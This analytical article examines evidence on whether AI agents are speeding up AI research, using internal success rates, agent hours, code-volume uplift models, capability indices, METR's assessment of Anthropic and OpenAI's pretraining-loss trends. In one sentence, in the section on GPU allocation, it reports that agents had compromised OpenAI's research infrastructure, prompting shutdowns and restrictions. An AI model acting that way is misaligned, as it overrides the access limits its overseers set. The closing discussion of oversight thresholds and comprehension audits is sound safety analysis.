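| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

Broader categories hide some of this variation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a 69% success rate for communication, the highest of the stages it has figures for. Launching a run and monitoring it both belong to Epoch AI's "run" stage, but agents succeed more than twice as often at one as at the other. An average for that stage would depend mostly on how much monitoring researchers delegated.

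### What can distort the success rates

A change in which tasks researchers delegate, which OpenAI warns about, could by itself produce a rise as large as the one it reports. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of well-specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are well specified, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the share of well-specified tasks grows to 72%, the success rate rises to 46%, although the agents have not improved.

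Success rates could also understate how much the agents have improved, because people trust them with harder work over time. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because one three-hour task can be far harder for an agent than another. To separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks, OpenAI could save a sample of March's tasks, with the code and data as they were then, and give them to October's agents. It would have to keep the later solutions out of the agents' reach.

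Leaving out uncertain outcomes can matter just as much. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have unclear outcomes and agents succeed at 28 of the other 60. The reported rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The unclear cases are unlikely to be typical, because it's much harder to see whether an agent interpreted the results correctly than whether a training run started. The classifier can also be wrong about the cases it does decide, particularly when nobody notices an agent's mistake until weeks later.

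### Agent hours, spending and experiments

OpenAI counts eight hours of agent activity as one agent-workday. Until June 2026, all the agents in its research organisation together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, Infobae reports, they ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. The August figure is per day worked, so it can't be compared directly with the October one. If staff work five days out of seven, the August figure is about 2.2 per calendar day, and agent use grew about 2.6-fold in two months, rather than the 1.8-fold calculated from the unconverted figures.

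An agent-workday does not equal a day of a person's work. Agents are often faster than people at the tasks they complete, but they fail at most longer tasks, and several may be trying to fix the same fault. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours may add a whole workday to the total, when a person would have checked the run a few times between other jobs. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of people in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen.

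Spending has grown even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figures were about $7,000, $11,000 and $23,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour for human labour, $2,400 would pay for two eight-hour days. But spending is an input, so the agents may not have done two days' worth of research. Spending would also rise if OpenAI released a more expensive model and staff used it in the same way as the old one. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that output, apparently meaning the text that agents produced, had grown 124-fold since December for the typical research employee. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures.

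High spending would be better evidence of usefulness if researchers had to give something up for it. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents for three months, but the trade was hypothetical.

The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research results than dollar figures are. In August, OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter since it began tracking the figure in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. The average also leaves out anyone who ran no experiments.

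Total GPU use can hide large changes in how a company divides its computing between models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. On August 7, it further restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model. In the next week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

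Volume is also a poor guide to who supplies the ideas. A suggestion that makes a new method work may take only a few sentences, so planning might still be a tiny share of agents' tokens even if they began to supply the best ideas. OpenAI learned who had contributed ideas by asking its researchers. They credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but a few gave Codex a share of the credit for GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

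### Google's and Anthropic's figures

According to the iXBT article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But staff delegated only 11.9% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still have to edit the other 88%, and they check every change before release.

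Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. If that is right, AI can write three-quarters of a laboratory's code without noticeably speeding up its research. But the conclusion relies partly on a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists, and people can overestimate or underestimate acceleration. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at about the same time that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, which can be true even if research has sped up only a little.

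Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI), says that a post-training team had begun to ask for an allowance of Argon, the company's newest model, instead of raw chips. If teams regularly made that choice within a fixed budget, it would be stronger evidence of the model's usefulness than a survey, because a team that overrated the model would be able to run fewer experiments. But one manager's anecdote doesn't show how often teams make that choice.

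Anthropic has published a broader figure. Infobae reports that in August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. "Led" here means roughly what it does on Epoch AI's scale, one level below full autonomy. Claude did none of the measured tasks entirely on its own. Comparing this 26% with Google's 11.9% reveals little about which company has automated more, because Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of research work and Google's covers complete delegation of code changes.

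### Real tasks and benchmark trends

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these records contradict the most influential charts of AI progress. He starts with METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Among the models METR has tested, the horizon doubled with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and Naam uses this as a rule of thumb to estimate the horizon for newer models. He then compares the estimates with the 80% time horizon of agents inside the companies.

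His figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. For Google, the figure is about nine minutes. The benchmark trend predicts tasks 41 times as long, a slightly larger gap than at OpenAI. The original AI 2027 scenario overestimates task length by a factor of more than 100.

If the gap stayed the same size, the forecasts would be right about the pace of progress, but their dates would be too early. Naam acknowledges that a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% length rose much more slowly between June and October than projected in the charts.

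OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The check assumes that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the two-to-four-hour group and 5.7 hours in the four-to-eight-hour group, the geometric midpoints. Fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two success rates gives these lengths.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October |
|---|---|---|
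| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% length hardly changed, as Naam says, but the 50% length doubled about every five months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. On these figures, agents at OpenAI have been getting better at longer tasks about as fast as the benchmarks suggest, without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The calculation is fragile because it uses only two points for each month, both at lengths well above the 80% results, and because any change in what researchers delegate would affect it. Naam had more detailed data and made adjustments that this calculation omits, so the exact match with his 16 minutes is probably a coincidence.

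Which threshold matters depends on how people use the agents. If a researcher can quickly spot and correct an agent's failures, an agent that succeeds half the time may save a lot of work. Paleka's argument in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* applies here too. A measure of unaided success counts a long task that needed some steering as a failure, even though the agent may have saved the researcher most of a day.

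Naam's evidence is therefore strong against forecasts that assume AI will soon do long research tasks alone, but weak against claims that it already speeds up researchers. It also leaves out most of the evidence from Anthropic, the company with the best-documented claim of acceleration. Naam says this is because Anthropic has not released comparable data and made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its October assessment. He considers that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

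### From lines of code to research uplift

Companies have counted code for longer than they have classified agents' tasks. Kwa's claim that individual researchers at Anthropic have an uplift above two rests on the company's eightfold rise in merged code. His simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a)

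Here, a is the share of time researchers spent on code before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer from people he has asked. He assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. If the amount of other work stays constant and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The simple model assumes that researchers keep dividing their time in the same way. They may not, so Kwa also uses the kind of production function that Whitfill and Wu applied to labour and compute. With s as the speedup in coding per hour, and σ as the ease with which code can substitute for other work, the model gives

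uplift = (a × s^(σ−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ−1))

rise in code = s^σ × uplift^(1−σ)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and a is one half, the value of σ determines the speedup and how time is divided.

| σ | Speedup in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

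The uplift is almost the same in every row. If researchers can code 23 times as fast but produce only eight times as much code, they must have moved much of their time to other work, which also raises their output. If they produce eight times as much code but code only 4.8 times as fast, they must be spending far more time on code because they find it so useful. Kwa therefore thinks that the amount of code is a better basis for estimating uplift than the speed of coding. In this model, σ also cannot be zero. At zero, code and other work would be useful only in fixed proportions, so researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their other work and would have no use for more than twice as much code.

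The result is much more sensitive to a. The simple model gives an uplift of 2.3 if researchers spent 40% of their time on code, as in the 100-hour project on near-duplicate documents, and exactly 2 if they spent a third of their time on it.

Kwa's estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, completed changes had an estimated 1.83 times as many added lines (between 1.2 and 2.6) when developers could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa replies that most of the growth came late. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and eight times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so longer code for the same task can't easily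 explain the later growth. He acknowledges that code could become more bloated as researchers stop reading it.

Researchers may also be writing code that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. The production function allows for some of this, because each extra piece of code adds less to research, but it assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. They may instead write more code because it has become fun or company policy encourages it. Anthropic also sells software, and writing more product code doesn't mean that research is going faster.

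Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who helped run the 2025 trial, thinks an uplift of two is plausible but that Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. If researchers spend half their time on code, that would give an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, slightly below what his simplest model gives.

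Anthropic could settle part of the dispute with data it already has. Recording how much time researchers now spend on code would show which row of the table is closest. Anthropic could also have an AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do, then compare how much is left. That would measure wordiness, but it would be harder to tell whether anybody needed the programs.

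### Code that nobody reverts and software that people use

Two studies of programmers outside the leading AI companies looked at what happened to the extra code written with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the firm did not later revert a larger share of them.

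The steady share of reverted changes is evidence against the idea that AI just produces more broken code. It is weaker evidence that the changes were valuable, because developers usually revert a change when it causes trouble, and a harmless but pointless one can stay in the code for years. An order to double output also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller changes, which would raise the number of changes even if they did no more work.

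*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that tracked work from coding through to software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the difference could be delay, because a release may take months to prepare. Testing, design and deciding what to build could also be slowing the release of the extra code.

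This result gives a rough check on Kwa's estimate. In his simple model, a 2.8-fold rise in code produces a 1.3-fold rise in releases if a is about 0.25. With the same exponent, Anthropic's eightfold rise would imply an uplift of about 1.7. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8-fold rise is the top of a range and releasing software is different from doing research. But it shows how much the estimate depends on the share of the work that coding used to take, which Kwa had to get by asking around.

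### What usage records add to benchmarks

Public benchmarks rarely ask an agent to launch or watch a large training run inside a company's own systems. OpenAI's records show that agents are good at one and poor at the other, so the company can see where its researchers still have to do the work. The records can also reveal changes that nobody set out to test. Posts in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels declined as agents took over troubleshooting, and as far as the company knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

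Changes in people's work are harder to interpret when management has caused them. Between January and September, the time that OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and reassignments, and says that growth picked up after its response to a security incident in July, so the increase may not show researchers moving to the work that AI can't do.

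OpenAI's November report separates research inputs, the research process and the resulting improvements in its models. Agent hours and spending are inputs, and success rates describe the process. A company could connect these measures to results by following each improvement from its first proposal to its adoption in a main model, recording the elapsed time, the hours people worked and the computing power used. TechRadar reports a small gain in speed at OpenAI, where testing an experimental tool used to take several days and now takes one.

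For the project on near-duplicate documents, such a record would show how quickly an agent wrote the filter and whether the filter reached the company's next large model sooner. The company would also have to weigh each improvement by how much it helped, or many tiny changes would look like faster progress. It would still have to estimate how much of the time saved came from AI and how much came from having more computers than the year before.

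## The pace of AI progress itself

Tracking each improvement through a company takes a lot of record-keeping, and outsiders seldom see the records. It is simpler to measure whether finished models are improving faster than they used to. If AI speeds up research, the gain should eventually appear in that measurement, regardless of how much code the staff write or how productive they believe they are. But this method requires putting models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale, and then working out why progress on that scale has sped up.

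### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers several years of progress. Most benchmarks that could distinguish between models in 2023 are now too easy, and the models of 2023 would fail nearly every task in the newest ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks that have been run on overlapping sets of models. Even if an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, Epoch AI can compare them using the scores of a third model that shares a benchmark with each.

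The calculation resembles the one behind modern IQ tests. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the equation, which written out in full is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If α is 1, the equation gives these scores.

| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
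|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

A model that scores 88% on this benchmark is therefore three units stronger than one that scores 27%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together, choosing those that best fit the scores.

The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI chooses them, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis points out that an earlier version of the scale had GPT-5 at 2.7. Only the gaps between models are meaningful, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies the same idea to the company's own test results, including results for unreleased models.

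### How to tell whether a trend has changed

The usual method is to draw one straight line through the scores of a company's best models before some date and another through the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives the example of an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so the pace has doubled.

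A company releases few leading models, so each one can change the measured trend substantially. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was weaker than Mythos Preview and only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Two models were too few to show whether progress had sped up for good or Anthropic had produced one unusually strong model.

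Slopes from different indices are also hard to compare. OpenAI's trend is 16.4 points a year and Epoch AI's is 14. That 17% difference is far less than a doubling, and the choice of benchmarks could account for all of it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more careful test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They checked how well each curve predicted later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They mainly compared the errors over the following six months. This procedure gives very flexible curves little advantage, because fitting past data closely does not help predict later models. The researchers also arranged the data in four ways, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

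Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) had accelerated compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. A pair of lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give an exact rate.

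The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and companies have not trained them much for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

This acceleration began in 2024, too early for AI's help with research to explain it. Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, says it began at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers. He doubts that AI sped up anyone at a leading company before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. A new training method can therefore roughly double the pace of progress, so faster progress is not by itself evidence of research automation.

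### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff used Anthropic's internal data to study the pace of AI progress at the company. They published their assessment on November 5. According to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's training efficiency, the computing power it used for each kind of training, its headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR also had survey results, counts of code, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done alone. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand. Two Anthropic specialists on the subject met METR's staff often and ran analyses for them. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

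METR found that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the report as saying that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

After considering the other evidence too, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which does not account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. Thomas notes that the estimate also varied more widely with the choice of method. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the project thought the rate had about doubled.

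Much of the difference from earlier estimates came from models the company had not released. The Indian Express reports that three such models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. thezvi thinks one could still argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in its rate.

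METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with high uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

### From faster scores to AI as the cause

To base a claim about research automation on the AECI, METR had to show that the models themselves were improving faster, that faster research was the reason, and that AI had sped up the research. Each inference could be wrong even if the one before it is right.

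A company's scores can rise faster than the usefulness of its models, because the index relies mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, so models are likely to improve fastest at them. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own three accelerating measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with agents' success on real research tasks also suggests that the two can improve at different rates. But the index may also understate progress. In its own summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

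Models can also improve faster without any change in the pace of research if the company puts more resources into them. METR's finding about training compute addresses the most obvious of these resources, and it is one of the stronger parts of the assessment because METR saw the figures. But Anthropic might also have added researchers, bought better data or run more experiments, which the finding doesn't cover.

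Popst suggests another possibility, that companies have been scaling up methods that initially used very little compute. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute. The company can increase it tenfold and raise total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase would bring the total to nearly double the original, and a third to about eleven times the original. Progress could be very fast during the early increases, when total compute hardly grows, and then slow down. METR had compute figures for each kind of training, so it could have checked for this. Outsiders can't tell what it found, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR has said only that it saw no strong sign of limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and that its view of these limits had changed several times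 as it got more information.

The role of AI is the hardest part to establish, because there is no comparison company with Anthropic's staff and computers but without Claude. METR relied on how researchers used the models, on interviews and, to a small extent, on staff surveys, which it considered weak evidence. New training methods or a better organised research team would produce the same faster rise in scores, and staff might credit the AI they had been using.

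On the report's central estimates, AI itself has multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.7, somewhat less than the headline doubling. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

### A slow baseline

Any ratio also depends on the period used for comparison. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose a hypothetical company's index rose by 10 points a year until the company adopted reasoning models in early 2025, and by 20 points a year afterward. Between March 2024 and October 2025, it would have had about 11 slow months and 8 fast ones, an average of 14.2 points a year. In the year after October 2025, it would still gain 20 points, 1.4 times that average. The calculation would show an acceleration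 since October 2025, but growth would have sped up months earlier and for a different reason.

An effect of this size could explain part of the 1.9 but hardly all of it. If the switch to reasoning models also brought a one-time jump, as Epoch AI found, that jump would raise the earlier period's average and lower the later ratio.

An average can also understate the recent pace. If Anthropic had improved its models 1.3 times as fast as before in the first half of the year and 2.5 times as fast in the second, the average would also be 1.9. METR's reasons why its estimate might be too low include signs that some growth rates had risen further.

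### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to thezvi, METR said that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its conclusions freely and say which of them depended on missing evidence. It also supplied a table of what it could and could not discuss.

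Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was studying. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

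The reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that worked would be valuable to any competitor, but it is a weaker reason for withholding every number. In April, when Anthropic's main published evidence was a staff survey, Redwood Research had asked the company to state precisely its official view and the views of senior staff, even if it had to keep some of the reasons for those views secret.

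The public can check the AECI trend only in outline and has to trust METR on the rest, which METR considers far from ideal. There are some reasons to trust it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR says that much of the evidence the public can't see has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them, so other experts with the same documents might have reached a different figure.

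### Scales without equal units

Even with all the data, a doubling of the pace would be meaningful only if equal steps on the index were equal improvements. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that a rise from 150 to 160 on the ECI is as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140.

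Epoch AI's arbitrary choice of zero and unit doesn't affect METR's ratio, which would still be 1.9 if Epoch AI multiplied every score by ten and added a hundred. Stretching one end of the scale would change the ratio. If each point near the top represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, a line twice as steep near the top would show no acceleration.

The spacing between models comes from the S-shaped curve in the equation. A rise in score from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and a rise from 95% to 98% counts as almost one. Other curves of similar shape can fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve mostly affects gaps between individual models and would not change the broad picture. Those gaps still matter for a comparison that depends on a handful of recent models.

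Lewis is more worried about how benchmarks are created. People design new tests to distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. If the tests changed in character when reasoning models arrived, that could be why both the ECI and METR's time horizon sped up. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

The same progress can also look steady or explosive depending on the scale. The ECI has risen roughly linearly while time horizons have grown exponentially, and Lewis considers the two charts essentially the same apart from the vertical axis. If each additional hour of human work in the time horizon were an equal gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress.

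This objection weakens the case for the exact figure of 1.9, because the newest models also have the highest scores, and a distortion at the top of the scale would look just like a recent acceleration. Comparing companies would help distinguish the two. If every company's line gets steeper once its models reach a certain score, the scale is probably distorted. If the lines get steeper only at companies that have begun to use strong models in their research, regardless of their scores at the time, a real acceleration is more likely.

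### Compute efficiency

Computing power does have equal units, so some researchers prefer to measure how much of it a given result requires. If a company needs a third as much computing power as it did last year to train a model to the same score, its compute efficiency has tripled. Chan and colleagues take this approach when they measure the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score.

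To estimate gains in training efficiency, a company trains several small models with its old methods and plots how their results improve with computing power. It then trains a model with the new methods and uses the plot to estimate how much computing power the old methods would have needed for the same result. If the new model used one unit and the old methods would have needed four, efficiency has risen fourfold. The estimate is least certain for the largest models, because nobody is likely to spend heavily on training one with outdated methods, so the old curve has to be extended beyond the models the company trained. Methods that help only at large scale do not show up in small trials. The estimate can also depend on which test is used to compare the models.

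These measurements help explain why METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose also that each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. To double the points gained per year, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold each year. If training compute still grew fourfold, better methods would have to supply a factor of 36 instead of 3. Measured in doublings per year, methods would have to improve 3.3 times as fast.

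These growth rates are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever progress depends partly on training compute and compute growth has not sped up. For the pace of model improvement to double, the pace of research on methods would then have to more than double. Someone who finds this implausible might conclude that the AECI exaggerates recent progress, or that Anthropic increased some other input.

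METR had Anthropic's figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, its use of data and its hardware, but little of this information is public. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, who said that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. On that view, outsiders who track only the size of companies' computing clusters would miss much of the acceleration.

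### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published another measure that does not depend on a mix of benchmarks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. The last column of the table converts each loss to a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

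| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and their training data grow, would have suggested a slowdown.

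The ratio is so large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Dividing by such a small slope means that a small error in the slope changes the ratio a lot. If the true earlier slope had been one and a half times as steep, the ratio would have been under five.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Predicting a longer token is harder, so losses per token before and after the change are not directly comparable, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but reports that OpenAI admits it has little test data that the models did not see in training. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would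 also do better on this test without necessarily being better at anything else.

Loss also has the problem of units. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero, but nobody knows where the floor is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the removable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects progress on this measure to slow near the floor even if the models' intelligence is rising quickly.

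Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. OpenAI's models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, mainly because the company taught them to reason, but their loss hardly changed. The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024 therefore barely shows in OpenAI's loss, while the one in 2026 is obvious. The ECI would show both if they affected test scores, but not which stage of training caused them.

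OpenAI explains its acceleration differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Both accounts could be right, because they concern different companies and different measures. But OpenAI sped up sharply in the same year as Anthropic, while using AI heavily, for reasons its own chief scientist considers mostly unrelated to automation. Pachocki expects AI's contribution to grow, and thinks a flood of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

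### When a measure should lead to action

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April 2026 the company judged that it was well short of this threshold. By about late September, according to thezvi, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku 5.5 card then reported 1.7 times. After METR's assessment in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

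Whether Anthropic had met the threshold depends on which acceleration counts. If the threshold covers all acceleration at a company that uses AI heavily, a doubled pace meets it. If it covers only the part that AI caused, METR's central estimates imply a speedup of about 1.7 times, just short of the threshold. The plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle the question on either reading. Anthropic nevertheless judged, in the November filing that Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold, partly because of what it expected from future models. McCandlish also promised a fuller report within weeks on the speed of progress inside the company and its position under its policy.

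When a company crosses such a threshold, both it and outsiders will usually notice late, because faster research shows up only in finished models. Epoch AI estimates that it could detect a doubling within two to three months, counted from when models produced by the faster research start to appear. Public estimates take even longer. Model 2 finished training in July, but the public didn't learn of its effect on the trend until November.

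The larger difficulty is deciding what to do at any given value. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) ask what value of the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues would indicate excessive risk. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity, delegation and agents' success, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company has said what levels would trigger limits. The paper also cites a survey in which AI researchers doubted that anyone could define good red lines for automated research. One respondent thought that making a red line more concrete would make it less relevant to the underlying danger.

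Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits tied to pretraining loss and other measures, and not train past a limit until they have reached a stated goal in understanding and monitoring their models. These limits would be easier to enforce than a limit on acceleration, because a company can measure a model's loss without estimating what would have happened without AI. Companies would first need a common test, since they train on different data. A limit on pretraining alone would also miss gains from later training.

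Bodkin and colleagues would act on human understanding instead of speed. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If the team working on near-duplicate documents were audited, its members would need to understand thoroughly how their filter was designed and how it behaves, and to know the results well. They would not be expected to explain what had changed inside the model to make it better at arithmetic.

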